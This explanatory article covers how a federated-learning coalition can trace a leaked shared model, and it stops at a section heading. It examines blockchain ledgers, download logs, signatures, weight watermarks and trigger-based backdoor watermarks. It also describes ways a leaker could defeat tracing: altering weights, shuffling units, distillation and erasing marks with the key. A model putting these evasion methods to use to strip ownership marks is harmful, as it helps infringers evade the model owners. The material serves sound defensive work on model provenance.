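# Tracing and deterring unauthorised use of a shared AI model outside the coalition that trained it

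## What does a coalition share, and how can the model leave it?

Hospitals, drug companies and allied armed forces sometimes want to train a machine-learning model together but cannot pool their data because of privacy law, trade secrecy or military security. Instead, each organisation trains the model on its own data and machines, and only the model travels between them. A group that trains and shares a model this way, under agreed rules, is a coalition, and the organisations in it are its members. Some coalitions also keep a ledger, an append-only record of the model's successive versions that the members hold jointly, often as a blockchain. Members can use the ledger to look up who changed the model and when, but it does not stop them from using the model, or passing it on, in ways the rules do not allow. Such outside use, which also includes the use of any model derived from the shared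 one, is hard to detect and even harder to trace to whoever is responsible.

Suppose ten hospitals train a model that reads scans, because no single hospital has enough scans to train a good one. A coordinator, called the server, the aggregator or the supervisor in papers, combines the hospitals' work and hands out each new version. Member 7 then passes version 40 to an outside firm, which starts selling scan readings to clinics that never joined the coalition.

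### What member 7 has on its disk

A scan-reading model of this kind is a neural network. It multiplies the brightness of every pixel by stored numbers, adds up the results and repeats the operation through many layers until it produces an output, such as the outline of an organ. The stored numbers, called weights, start out random. Training runs the network on scans with known answers and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The architecture sets how many layers there are and how they connect. *Secure Architectures Implementing Trusted Coalitions for Blockchained Distributed Learning (TCLearn)* (Lugan, Desbordes and colleagues, 2019), a design from the Université catholique de Louvain in Belgium, uses "model" to mean the architecture and the weights together.

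RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, found that a thief who has obtained the weights of a frontier language model needs only two more things to use it. These are computing power and the model's architecture, which the thief might infer from the structure of the weights. The thief avoids the cost of training, which RAND cited as a reported $78 million for GPT-4, against an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words). RAND also counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024.

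RAND was writing about language models that fill terabytes, and it considers their size helpful for spotting an unauthorised copy. A scan reader is far smaller, so the hospitals should expect less help from its size. RAND also recommends that AI companies keep the weights behind an interface that resists copying. The hospitals lack this protection because Member 7 has to adjust the weights in order to train, whereas most users of a language model never need to touch them.

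### How the copy got there

In federated learning, members keep their data and send only model updates to be combined. Round 40 among the ten hospitals would go roughly like this. The coordinator sends out version 39. Each hospital trains it for a while on its own scans, which leaves ten slightly different sets of weights, and returns its set (or just the change from version 39). The coordinator then averages them, weight by weight:

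W = λ₁W₁ + λ₂W₂ + … + λ₁₀W₁₀

Here W₁ to W₁₀ are the hospitals' weights, and the λs are shares that add up to 1. *ZK-Trace* (Karim, Raichur and colleagues, 2026) sets each member's share in proportion to its number of training samples. If member 7 holds a fifth of all the scans, λ₇ is 0.2. If a particular weight is 0.30 at member 7 and averages 0.25 over the other nine, its combined value is 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.26. The coordinator does this for every weight, calls the result version 40 and sends it back.

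Not every member has to train in every round. In *BlackCATT* (Rodríguez-Lois, Brau and colleagues, 2026), the coordinator picks a random subset of members to train in each round but sends the next version of the model to all of them. Member 7 could therefore hold version 40 without having contributed to round 40.

TCLearn trains the model sequentially instead of averaging members' updates. A member fetches the current version, trains it on a batch of local data and uploads the change. Randomly selected members then test the candidate, partly on a common set of cases and partly on their own, and vote on whether to accept it. Lugan and colleagues tried sequential training on a network that outlines the bladder in scans of 339 prostate-cancer patients. They split the database into pieces to represent different partners and reached 88.4% accuracy, against 88.7% when they trained on everything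 at once. The result is encouraging, although pieces of one database are probably more alike than the archives of different hospitals.

For tracing, the two arrangements differ mostly in timing. A federated round sends version 40 to ten hospitals at about the same time, and the copies are identical unless the coordinator makes them differ. In TCLearn, a member gets a version when it asks for one. Either way, the member gets a complete working copy, except under TCLearn's most guarded design, where it only handles an encrypted one.

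### Four challenges and three kinds of coalition

Lugan and colleagues listed four security challenges that such a coalition faces:

- Degradation: a member may train the model on unsuitable data, through malice or clumsiness, and the coalition has to catch and reject the resulting update.
- Data privacy: someone may be able to reconstruct part of a member's training data from the updates it sends.
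- Confidentiality: if the model is meant to stay secret, the coalition must guard both the model and the updates against deliberate and accidental leaks.
- Traceability: the blockchain holds every modification but "does not prevent unauthorized use of the shared model outside the coalition".

TCLearn comes in three versions because the importance of confidentiality and traceability depends on how far the members trust each other. In TCLearn-A, the members make the model public, so there are no leaks to trace, and each member is responsible only for the privacy of its own data. TCLearn-B is for members who trust one another but want to keep the model private. They store it in a vault that logs each download. TCLearn-C uses encryption to keep the model private when members do not trust one another. The designers rate traceability as absent in A, basic in B and developed in C, based on their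 own assessment of the features rather than on tests.

The ten hospitals would probably have described themselves as a TCLearn-B coalition when they signed up. Member 7 has shown that they needed more.

### The ways out

A model can leave a coalition by several routes, and the coalition knows who it gave the copy to in only some of them.

| Route | In the ten-hospital case | Known recipient? |
| --- | --- | --- |
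| Use beyond the agreement | Member 7 reads scans for paying private clinics | Yes, and the recipient is the user |
| Passing on | Member 7 gives version 40 to the firm | Yes, member 7; the firm is a stranger |
| Keeping it after quitting | Member 7 resigns after round 40 and carries on using its copy | Yes |
| Theft from a member | An intruder copies version 40 from member 7's server | Yes, but the recipient is the victim |
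| Theft from the coordinator | An intruder copies the coordinator's files | Not necessarily |

Cheng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *FedOT*, warn that members may pass the model on by distributing or reselling it. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EmbTracker*, likewise assume that any member may leak the working copy it receives. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues put more weight on selfish use, in which a member takes the model for its own purposes at any point in training once the model performs well enough. Of these cases, selfish use is closest to that of a member who quits and keeps its copy. Quitting is harder to judge than the other routes because the coalition properly gave the member its copy, and only the coalition's rules can settle whether the right to use it ends with membership.

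Tracing a copy to its recipient does not establish who leaked it. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Traceability of AI Models* (2024), a report from the European telecommunications standards body, describes how a model can be stolen by intercepting it on the way to a device or by reading the weights off the device. A thief who took member 7's copy would also have any mark that identifies member 7. The coordinator could also be the source, since it holds the copies it issues. Karim and colleagues concede that their scheme cannot distinguish a leak by the server from a leak by the member who received the same copy.

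The firm also does not have to run version 40 unchanged. It can train the weights further on its own scans. It can also use distillation, which copies the model's behaviour without its weights by training a new model to imitate its answers.

### What a leak costs

The hospitals' loss is mostly financial, because the firm is selling a model they paid to build. Cheng and colleagues also identify a privacy risk, since a leaked model may reveal something about its training data.

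Allied forces have more at stake. *A Conceptual Architecture for Contractual Data Sharing in a Decentralised Environment* (Barclay, Preece and colleagues, 2019) describes partners that operate in neighbouring regions and train a common model to tell insurgents from civilians, or to recognise vehicles by their sound. The partners may be unable to exchange the raw data, because satellite links are slow and because a very sharp image reveals how good the camera is. *Federated Learning for Coalition Operations* (Verma, Calo and colleagues, 2019) works through a similar case with the United States, the United Kingdom and an invented country, Kish, and lists varying trust among partners as one difficulty. A straightforward inference is that an enemy with a leaked model could try disguises and vehicles on it until some went unrecognised.

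Karim and colleagues describe the same danger for stations that monitor interference with satellite navigation. The stations share a classifier that recognises jamming and false signals. An adversary who obtains one station's copy can examine which kinds of jamming it misses, and this may harm anyone who relies on satellite positioning or timing.

This difference affects how useful late tracing is. The hospitals may still be able to claim the lost income if they identify member 7 a year late, but if the station operator identifies the leaking station a year late, the adversary has had a year of undetected jamming.

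### Preventing, noticing, attributing, deterring

Writing on this subject often fails to distinguish four aims. Preventing outside use means making it impossible or useless. ETSI describes a lock in which the owner trains the network to work properly only on a chip that holds a secret key. Member 7 would have the chip, so this lock might stop the outside firm but still leave member 7 free to use the model to read scans for private clinics. Noticing outside use means finding out that the firm's product contains the coalition's model. Attributing it means establishing whose copy the firm has. Deterring it means that member 7 considers the sale and decides against it.

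Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the others. A mark that identifies member 7 beyond doubt is useless if nobody examines the firm's product. Deterrence depends on what member 7 expects to happen, so a mediocre test could deter it if the penalty is heavy, and even an excellent test could not if member 7 has never heard of it. Lugan and colleagues introduce their traceability challenge with a failure of prevention, then call for tracing as the remedy and give deterrence as its purpose, all within two sentences. Cheng and colleagues also write of deterring malicious members, but their design discourages members from removing the mark, because removal spoils the images the model produces. A member who leaks the model with the mark still in it loses no image quality.

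### Marks and checks

To notice or attribute outside use, the coalition has to test a suspect model, and much depends on how far the tester can get inside it. A white-box check reads the suspect model's weights. A black-box check only sends the model inputs and reads its outputs. White-box marks can carry more information and are more reliable, as Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues acknowledge, but they think it unlikely that a suspect's weights will be open to inspection. The hospitals could run a black-box check by posing as a customer of the firm. (ETSI calls the two settings "full-knowledge" and "zero-knowledge". Its "zero-knowledge" has nothing to do with the zero-knowledge proofs of cryptography, from which ZK-Trace takes its name and which let people prove that they know a secret without revealing it.)

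A watermark is a hidden signal deliberately put into a model. For a black-box check, the signal is usually a set of triggers, which are inputs to which the model has learned to give an agreed, unusual output. An ownership watermark is in every copy and shows that a model came from the coalition. With only this watermark, the ten hospitals would know that the firm's model is theirs, but all ten would remain under suspicion. A recipient watermark differs from copy to copy and shows which member received a copy. Members can counter recipient watermarks through collusion, which means combining their copies so that no single recipient watermark stands out.

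For image generators, Cheng and colleagues combine both kinds in one string of n bits. The first r bits are the same for every member, and the remaining n − r bits differ between members. The tester recovers the string from an image generated by the suspect model and checks the first r bits. If enough of them match, the tester looks for the member whose own bits fit best. Four member-specific bits give sixteen patterns, which is enough for ten hospitals if every bit is recovered correctly, but a real scheme needs more bits.

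A fingerprint, by contrast, is a property that a trained model has without anyone adding it, and that a tester can use to recognise models derived from it. For example, the exact boundary where a network's answer changes from one class to another can serve as a fingerprint. Papers use the word in two senses, however. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues explain in a footnote that tracing research traditionally called the recipient's mark a fingerprint, whereas work on model ownership usually means an inherent property. Karim and colleagues keep the older usage, so the "fingerprint" in ZK-Trace is a recipient watermark. ETSI uses one heading for both methods that plant marks near the class boundary and methods that only analyse the boundary.

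Each of these tests has a false accusation rate, which is the probability that it identifies an innocent member as a leaker, and a miss rate, which is the probability that it identifies no guilty member. Once the first r bits have matched, the best-fit search in FedOT always returns a member, however poor the fit. If a coalition requires a closer match before accusing anyone, it will accuse fewer innocent members but miss more leakers.

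## Why does a ledger of modifications not stop use outside the group?

Member 7 can sell version 40 without adding an entry to the ledger. Members add an entry when one of them proposes a change to the model, and a sale doesn't change the model. Even if the hospitals found a way to record sales, the ledger would still fail them in other ways because of how it works.

### Hashes and chains

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short, fixed-length string called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 gives 256 bits whether the input is one word or a complete set of weights, and anyone who hashes the same file gets the same string. In a master's thesis supervised by two of the TCLearn designers, Boland (2020) describes the two properties that make hashes useful here. It is very hard to work back from a hash to a file that produces it, and very hard to find two files with the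 same hash. A hospital that downloads version 40 and gets the hash in the ledger can therefore be confident that it has the exact file the coalition approved. Files that differ by a single bit have hashes with no visible resemblance, so comparing hashes can show that two files differ but not by how much.

A blockchain makes it hard to alter an old entry unnoticed, but it does nothing about events that nobody entered. Each entry, called a block, contains the hash of the one before it. Suppose someone edits block 38 to credit member 7 with another hospital's work. The hash of block 38 no longer matches the value stored in block 39. Correcting block 39 changes its own hash and breaks the match in block 40, and so on to the end of the chain. For the forgery to succeed, the other members would also have to replace their own copies of the chain with the forged one.

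### What a block contains and who approves it

In the design by Lugan and colleagues, every accepted version of the model gets a block with seven fields. If the ten hospitals used TCLearn and member 3 had trained version 40, the block might look like this (the values are invented):

| Field | Block for version 40 |
| --- | --- |
| Block index | 40 |
| Timestamp | 3 March, 14:05 |
| Hash of the previous block | 7c1e… |
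| Hash of the model's parameters | a93f… |
| User ID | Member 3, who trained this version |
| Users' strengths | Ten numbers, one per member, used in choosing validators |
| Block hash | e05b… |

The weights are not in the block, only their hash. There is also no field for who has received version 40.

The validators are the randomly selected members who test each new version. A member's chance of selection depends on its strength:

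Sᵢ = 1/N + Dᵢ/D

N is the number of members, D is the number of samples that have gone into the model, and Dᵢ is the number that member i supplied. In a group of ten, if member 7 supplied a fifth of the scans, its strength is 1/10 + 1/5 = 0.3. A hospital that supplied a twentieth has a strength of 0.15, so member 7 should become a validator about twice as often.

The validators first compare their results on the common test cases, to confirm that they all have the same working model, and then add the results from their own. Lugan and colleagues ask for an improvement on the previous version, subject to a threshold. Boland describes the rule as tolerating a small drop in performance, which seems more workable. In his experiments with handwritten digits, training on another 250 images reduced the network's error only 58.2% of the time, compared with 82.9% for 2,500 images. A strict demand for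 improvement would therefore reject a lot of honest work. (The formula in the TCLearn preprint has its inequality the wrong way round. As printed, it would accept only candidates that performed worse than the version they replace.)

A randomly chosen validator then writes the block, and the others check it and vote. Two thirds of them have to agree, so with six validators it takes four. If neither acceptance nor rejection gets two thirds, another validator writes the block and they try again.

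These checks cover only the quality of an update and the correctness of its block. Member 7 could pass them all for years while selling each new version.

### Following version 40 out of the hospital

The leak exposes four gaps, and the first is that copying a file creates no transaction. Member 7 fetches version 40, confirms that the hash matches and stores the file, as every member does. An employee then copies the file onto a drive and hands it to the firm. Nobody has proposed an update, so the validators have nothing to vote on and no block is added to the chain.

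People may expect more from a blockchain because of digital money. Boland explains that users of a financial blockchain check that a payer has enough money before accepting a payment. A thief who copies the payer's files gains no extra money, because spending it requires a new entry that the other users accept. Running a copied model requires no such entry, and the copy works as well as the original.

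The hospitals therefore have to discover the firm's product some other way. Lederer, Mayer and Rauber (2023), in *Identifying Appropriate Intellectual Property Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, call ownership checks a weak form of protection because the owner must already know of or suspect the unauthorised use and have some access to the suspect model. Hashes require more access than most ownership checks because the hospitals need the file itself, which they cannot get if the firm only sells scan readings over the internet.

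Suppose that an employee of the firm sends them the file anyway. They compute its hash, get a93f… and find it in block 40. This is very strong evidence that the firm has version 40, but it doesn't show which member leaked it, because they all hold identical copies. The only hospital that block 40 identifies by user ID is member 3, which trained that version, so a careless reader of the ledger might accuse it even though it had nothing to do with the sale.

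The coordinator could instead give each hospital a slightly different copy and record ten hashes. If member 7's copy leaked unchanged, its hash would then identify member 7. But the firm can change the hash by adding a millionth to one of the model's millions of weights, which makes no practical difference to the readings, and the new hash will not be in the ledger. Further training, rounding the weights to save memory or saving them in another format also changes the hash, so a copy can stop matching the ledger without any intent to deceive. Recipient watermarks are meant to make the copies differ in a way that survives such changes.

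Finally, the firm runs the model. Its computer loads the weights and computes the outline of an organ without consulting the ledger. The hospitals could add a block that declares version 40 withdrawn, and honest members would stop using it, but the firm's computer could still run it. The ledger can prevent use only on machines whose owners have set them to check it, and the firm has good reason not to do so.

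### What the vault and its log add

TCLearn-B partly fills the first gap by keeping files in an encrypted vault outside the blockchain, where the supervisor records each download in a journal. The blocks contain only links to the files. Storing the files separately keeps the chain small and lets the coalition decide who may download what, but Lugan and colleagues acknowledge that the vault is a single point of failure.

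Suppose the journal shows that only seven of the ten hospitals downloaded version 40 before the leak. If all ten were equally likely to be the culprit at first, the probability for each of the seven rises from 10% to about 14%. This narrows the suspects to seven, but it is not nearly enough evidence to accuse any one of them.

Even a list of seven depends on some generous assumptions:

- The hospitals know which version leaked. If the firm has altered the file, they may not know whose downloads to look up.
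- They know when it leaked. In practice they may only know when they found the firm's product, and if two more hospitals downloaded version 40 between the sale and the discovery, there are nine suspects.
- The journal is complete. The supervisor keeps it outside the chain and could delete a line, though putting a hash of the journal into the ledger every day would make later deletions visible.
- No hospital got its copy from another hospital.

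The journal is also much less useful in ordinary federated learning. There, the coordinator may send every version to every member, in which case all ten hospitals would be on the list.

Repeated leaks would help narrow the list of possible sources. A firm that wants an up-to-date product may well come back for version 46. If six hospitals downloaded that version and only four of them also downloaded version 40, the list shrinks to four, provided the same member supplied both. Lugan and colleagues also suggest using the journal to ration downloads, for example by how much each member has contributed. Rationing would limit how many versions member 7 could sell, but the firm can build a business on a single version.

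Because the firm can ignore the ledger, TCLearn-C gives the hospitals only an encrypted model. To read a scan, a hospital encrypts it, runs the model on the encrypted numbers, which homomorphic encryption allows, and sends the result to the supervisor, who alone can decrypt it. The firm could not use a stolen copy by itself, though member 7 might still submit the firm's scans as its own. The drawbacks are that no hospital can read a scan without the supervisor and that the calculations need considerable memory and computing power.

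### Would a better record help?

An obvious fix is to use a similarity-preserving hash, often called a "fuzzy" hash, which tolerates small changes by giving similar outputs for similar inputs. Fuzzy hashes that match unchanged runs of bytes would probably work badly here, because further training slightly changes nearly every weight. A hash computed from the weights' numerical values would work better.

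One way to build it is to treat the weights as an arrow in a space with millions of dimensions and cut that space with random planes through the origin. Each plane gives one bit, 1 if the arrow lies on one side and 0 if it lies on the other. Two arrows at an angle θ to each other get the same bit with probability 1 − θ/180°. If the firm's training turns the arrow by 5 degrees, each bit stays the same with probability 97%, so with 256 planes about 249 bits should match. An unrelated model would typically lie at about 90 degrees and match on about 128.

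This partly solves the problem of changed weights, but the hospitals still need the firm's file, and the hash still cannot distinguish between members who received the same version. It may also lengthen the list of suspects, because versions 39 and 41 resemble version 40 and the hospitals may have to check the download records for all three. The firm can also defeat this method easily by shuffling the units within each layer, along with their connections. The network then gives the same answers, but its weights are in a different order, so the arrow points in a different direction.

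Licences on a blockchain address the firm's failure to check the record. *Is Your AI Truly Yours?* (Sai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents IBIS, a system with on-chain registries of datasets, licences and models. IBIS is designed mainly for owners of training data who want AI companies to obtain permission, but a model's owner can also license it to someone who builds on it. The hospitals could therefore register version 40 and license it to a firm.

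Before training, a company using IBIS registers a dataset and looks for a matching licence. A smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain, then checks whether the licence is valid given facts such as the date and the country where the company operates. If there is no valid licence, the two sides negotiate and sign one. After training, the company registers the new model with links to the datasets and models it was built from.

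For the hospitals, the most useful part is probably the signed licence. It could end a member's right to use the model when the member leaves the coalition, which would settle whether a hospital that quits may keep its copy. An expiry date would also let an honest firm know that its permission had run out. But a firm that bought version 40 from member 7 would not register it, and nothing in IBIS would stop its computer from running the file. Copying the file would still leave no entry in the ledger, and IBIS provides no way to tell the hospitals' copies apart or recognise an altered one. Sai and colleagues tested how fast the system retrieves records (about 1.5 seconds for a model's datasets and 3 seconds for its licences), but retrieval speed does not show whether IBIS would catch a company that never registers its copy.

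The third candidate is a signature. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends that producers sign their models. A producer hashes each of the model's files, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest with a cryptographic key tied to its identity. The recipient checks the signature, hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its catalogue.

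Signing narrows the last gap, because clinics that check signatures can refuse models without a trusted one. But the signature sits in a separate file, which the firm can delete. The firm can also add its own signature, since CoSAI expects anyone who modifies a model to attach a new one. If the firm signed a false account of the model's origin, the hospitals would at least have a record that the firm made the false claim.

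CoSAI lists detecting unauthorised distribution among the benefits of signing, but gives only a narrow case. If producer B signs all its models, another party cannot release a model and pass it off as B's. The hospitals have the reverse problem, because the firm wants to pass off their model as its own. Signing also does not make the copies distinguishable or record the sale, and a model with a changed weight still no longer matches its signature. CoSAI lists federated learning among the settings that need further research.

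### The distance between a record and a proof

All these repairs depend on somebody entering true information. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what blockchains and AI can do for each other, stresses that a blockchain can protect a statement from later tampering but cannot guarantee that it was true when recorded. If a faulty detector labels an AI-generated picture as human-made, the blockchain preserves the mistake. Even working equipment can produce a misleading record. If someone uses a camera that signs its pictures to photograph an AI-generated image on a screen, the result will carry valid credentials as a photograph.

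Allen and colleagues similarly argue that a record of the training data does not prove that the developer used that data. Even if it did, the weights would also depend on the training procedure and the computers used, and most training is too random for anyone to verify the weights by repeating it. They also point out that an entry stating that model X gave answer Z to question Y does not show that anyone ran model X. Proving that is possible, but it requires special hardware or cryptography that takes a lot of computation.

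TCLearn's ledger is somewhat stronger evidence than a bare statement, because the validators have tested each version themselves. Block 40 is good evidence that a model with a certain hash existed and that several hospitals found it acceptable. It is weaker evidence that member 3 trained the model on its own patients' scans, as member 3 claims. It is no evidence of what happened to the copies afterwards, so member 7 cannot cite a clean ledger as evidence of its innocence.

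### What the drug companies recorded

A real coalition has kept a ledger of this kind. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022) describes MELLODDY, a three-year European project in which ten pharmaceutical companies used federated learning to train models that predict the effects of candidate drugs. The models had a "trunk" shared by all ten companies and a private "head" for each company's own prediction tasks.

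Bio-IT World's *MELLODDY Using Federated Learning To Improve Drug Development* (2019) compared the planned ledger to a bank statement, a log of all activities, which partners could request after a training run. According to Pistoia Alliance's *Project MELLODDY webinar Q&A*, the ledger stored the non-sensitive metadata needed to organise the computations and trace operations "within the platform". A central service could have stored the same information, but the companies would then have had to trust its operator not to alter it. Avoiding that dependence is a good reason for competitors to want a ledger, but it is unrelated to preventing leaks.

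Owkin, which supplied the platform, makes a broader claim in *federated learning in healthcare building trust through traceability*, promising the traceability of "all interactions". But in Technology Networks' *Maximizing Drug Discovery Success With Machine Learning*, Owkin's Mathieu Galtier more accurately limits this to operations "occurring on the network". Similarly, a bank statement lists a cash withdrawal but not what the customer bought with the cash.

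Oldenhof and colleagues report 219 "compute plans" on the network in the third year. Each plan was a graph of training, aggregation and evaluation tasks, and the platform registered it before running it. A training task specified the algorithm, the data and the earlier tasks whose results it used. A partner could use these records to reconstruct in great detail how a model was made.

The project also produced an open-source package that let outside data scientists use the finished models to make predictions for new molecules, and the companies planned to use the models in their internal work. Neither activity would have needed another training run on the platform, so the training records would presumably not show either one.

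MELLODDY's published risk analysis concentrates on a different danger, that one company might work out which compounds a competitor had been studying. An attacker who saw a single company's update could tell with over 90% accuracy whether a given compound was in that company's training data. The platform therefore combined the updates under encryption so that nobody could see an individual one. The analysis assumes that partners follow the training protocol and then try to infer secrets from what they receive. A partner could follow that protocol and still give the trunk to a contractor. Every company had the same trunk, so its hash would not have shown which one leaked it. If the company had also leaked its private head, that might have identified it.

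### What a ledger does well

The ledger is still useful for detecting tampering and restoring earlier versions. If an intruder replaces version 40 in the vault with a doctored file, the next hospital to download it will see that the hash is wrong. Allen and colleagues recommend blockchains for this purpose, for instance to let users of a freely published model check that they have the authentic weights. If TCLearn's members discover corruption late, they can go back to an earlier version and use the hashes to confirm that they have restored the right one.

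The chain also fixes the order of contributions. Block 40 contains the hash of block 39, so its author must have written it later, whatever the clocks at the two hospitals showed. This matters when members argue about who improved the model and when, or how to share the income from it.

Dates are slightly less secure than order, because they depend on the validators to reject a false timestamp, but they should be reliable enough for most disputes. If the firm claims to have built its model in June, the hospitals can produce their file of version 40, let anyone hash it and point to the matching hash in a block from March. They would still need another test to connect the firm's altered model to that file. To prepare for it, they can record the hash of a secret watermark key in the same ledger, which shows that the key existed by that date without revealing it.

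## How can a coalition recognise its own model later?

The firm has trained version 40 further on its own scans, so the hash of its file no longer matches any in the ledger. To show that the firm's product still contains their model, the hospitals need a signal that survives small changes to the weights. They can plant an ownership watermark before the model leaves the coalition or look for a fingerprint afterwards. Both methods can link the firm to the coalition, but they can't single out member 7.

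### A message in the weights

Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, hid a string of bits in the weights of a network, which they believed nobody had done before. Their key is a secret matrix X, a table of random numbers with a row for each bit and a column for each weight that carries the message. To read bit j, the tester multiplies every weight by the entry in its column of row j, adds up the products and looks only at the sign:

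bⱼ = 1 if Xⱼ₁w₁ + Xⱼ₂w₂ + … ≥ 0, otherwise 0

Suppose that four weights, 0.30, −0.20, 0.10 and 0.40, have to carry the message 101, and that the hospitals have drawn this matrix:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Sum before | Sum after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Row 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Row 2 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | −0.5 | −0.40 | −0.275 |
| Row 3 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 | −0.35 | 0.10 |

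At first the signs give 100, so the third bit is wrong. If training adds a tenth of row 3 to the weights, they become 0.40, −0.05, 0.15 and 0.30, and the signs give 101. These changes are large, but when a row covers hundreds of weights, each weight can change much less.

Training makes the adjustment through an extra term in the loss, the number that training reduces:

E = E₀ + λE_R

E₀ measures mistakes on the ordinary task, E_R measures how poorly the sums encode the message, and λ sets the balance between them (Uchida and colleagues used 0.01). For a bit that should be 1, E_R adds a penalty of log(1 + e^(−sum)). The penalty for the third bit in the example is therefore 0.88 when its sum is −0.35, 0.64 when it is 0.10 and 0.007 when it is 5. Because the penalty keeps falling after the sign is right, training keeps pushing the sum further from zero, and later changes to the weights have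 to bring it all the way back before the bit flips.

Uchida and colleagues tested this on a network that sorts small pictures into ten classes. They put a 256-bit mark into a layer with 576 usable numbers, and the network's error rate was 7.97%, compared with 8.04% without the mark. The mark stayed intact after further training, and also after they deleted the smallest 65% of the layer's weights. When they instead wrote the mark into a finished network without regard for its task, the error rate had risen to 10.57% by the time all the bits were correct. The hospitals should therefore add such a mark during training.

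Shuffling the layer's filters defeats a similarity-preserving hash, but it doesn't change the 576 numbers, because they are averages over those filters. Shuffling the previous layer's filters would still reorder the averages. The hospitals would then have to compare the firm's file with version 40 and undo the shuffle before reading the message.

An unmarked network also yields a message, since every sum has a sign. But if the hospitals drew X at random, each bit from an unrelated network is like a fair coin toss, so about half of the 256 bits will match the hospitals' message. The probability that at least three quarters match is less than one in a hundred trillion.

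### Triggers with agreed answers

If the firm only sells readings over the internet, the hospitals can't see the weights of its model, so they have to put the mark in the model's behaviour. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) did this with 100 abstract images that served as triggers. They gave each image a random class, such as "automobile", and added two of the images to every batch of ordinary training pictures.

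The marked networks gave the agreed answer to all 100 triggers, and their accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly changed. With ten classes, accuracy was 93.42% for the unmarked network, 93.65% when Adi and colleagues added the triggers to a finished network, and 93.81% when the triggers were present from the start of training. The unmarked network gave the agreed answer to 7 of the 100 triggers. In a similar test with a hundred classes, the unmarked network did so for one.

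Abstract images are an awkward choice for a scan reader, because the firm could refuse any input that doesn't look like a scan. ETSI warns that such triggers are easy to tell from normal inputs and particularly vulnerable to removal. One alternative in its report is to add a logo or some noise to real inputs. The hospitals would have to be very sure that no scanner ever produces the same pattern by accident, since the model has learned to misread it. Another option is to tie the triggers to features that the model uses for its normal work. This makes them harder to remove but can lower accuracy by up to 20%, which would not be worth it in a hospital.

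Lederer and colleagues found that most research on model watermarks concerns image classification, but a network that outlines organs doesn't assign images to classes. Uchida's mark should transfer easily because reading it doesn't involve the network's outputs. To use triggers, the hospitals would need to agree on unusual outlines and recalculate how often an unrelated model would produce them.

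### How often would an unrelated model match?

Suppose that the hospitals' model sorts each scan into one of ten findings and that they have planted 20 triggers. An unrelated model agrees with any one label a tenth of the time, so it should match about two of them. The probability that it matches exactly m is

P(m) = C(20, m) × 0.1ᵐ × 0.9²⁰⁻ᵐ

where C(20, m) is the number of ways to choose m triggers from 20. For 12 matches this comes to 125,970 × 0.1¹² × 0.9⁸, or about 5.4 in 100 million. Adding the probabilities for 13 to 20 matches brings the total to about 6 in 100 million.

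The hospitals may have to require fewer matches, because the firm's training can weaken the triggers. The table shows the trade-off if each trigger still works 60% of the time in the firm's model.

| Matches required out of 20 | An unrelated model passes | The firm's model fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 4.3% | 0.03% |
| 8 | 0.04% | 2% |
| 12 | 0.000006% | 40% |

A threshold of eight matches seems sensible for testing one suspect. If the hospitals screened a thousand products, they should expect about 0.4 false matches, so they would want a stricter threshold. Using more triggers reduces both false matches and misses. With 100 triggers, the hospitals could require 35 matches. An unrelated model would reach that threshold less than once in a billion tests, and the hospitals would almost never miss a model in which 60% of the triggers still worked.

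The assumption that an unrelated model agrees one time in ten is safe if the hospitals draw every label at random and independently, even though networks behave oddly on odd inputs. If an unrelated model puts all abstract images under "fracture", about a tenth of the random labels will still be "fracture". Adi and colleagues found 7 matches where the calculation predicts 10 and 1 where it predicts 1, which fits this well. The assumption fails for a variant that ETSI describes, in which all the triggers share one label. A model that puts every strange picture in that class would match all 20, and with ten classes this could happen as often as one time in ten.

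Chance matches are much more likely when there are fewer classes. If the scan reader has only two outputs, "tumour" and "no tumour", an unrelated model matches at least 12 of 20 triggers 25% of the time, and all 20 about once in a million tests.

Testing also uses up the triggers, because anyone who has seen them can retrain the model to respond to them differently. Adi and colleagues suggest planting several sets and revealing a new one each time, although a network can hold only a limited number before it becomes less accurate. Even querying the firm's service would reveal triggers to the firm, so the hospitals should hold some back for any later dispute.

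### Who embeds the mark, and who keeps the key?

A single company can mark its own model and keep the key secret, but ten hospitals have to decide who marks the model and holds the key. If every hospital gets the key, so does member 7, which could then easily remove the mark. In the example with four weights, member 7 could subtract a tenth of row 3 to turn the third bit back to 0. It could reset any other bit the same way, with little effect on how the model reads scans.

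Several earlier schemes for federated learning avoid this by leaving everything to the coordinator. The hospitals then have to trust the coordinator to keep the key safe and run the test when they ask, even though the coordinator could be the source of the leak. The coordinator may also have no scans to use for training the mark into the model. Uchida and colleagues embedded a mark using the network's own predictions in place of correct labels, with an error rate of 7.75%. That method would suit a coordinator that had some scans but no diagnoses.

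Each hospital could instead embed its own mark during its own training, with its own key, but the coordinator then weakens each mark by averaging the ten sets of weights. Suppose that every hospital pushes its weights a distance of 1 in its own secret random direction. The average contains only a tenth of each push, so a hospital that tests for its own mark finds it at a tenth of its original strength. Random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so the pushes don't reinforce one another, and their average has a length of about √10/10, or 0.32. For K members, the average has a length of about 1/√K, and each member's own part is 1/K. If all ten hospitals pushed in the same direction, the average would keep the full length of 1.

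The hospitals could make up for this by embedding their marks more strongly, which would reduce the model's accuracy somewhat. Their marks would also interfere with each other if they used the same small layer. When Uchida and colleagues wrote a second 256-bit mark over the first, 30.9% of the first mark's bits came out wrong in a layer with 576 usable numbers, 8.6% in one with 1,152 and 0.4% in one with 2,304.

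### Splitting one key among ten hospitals

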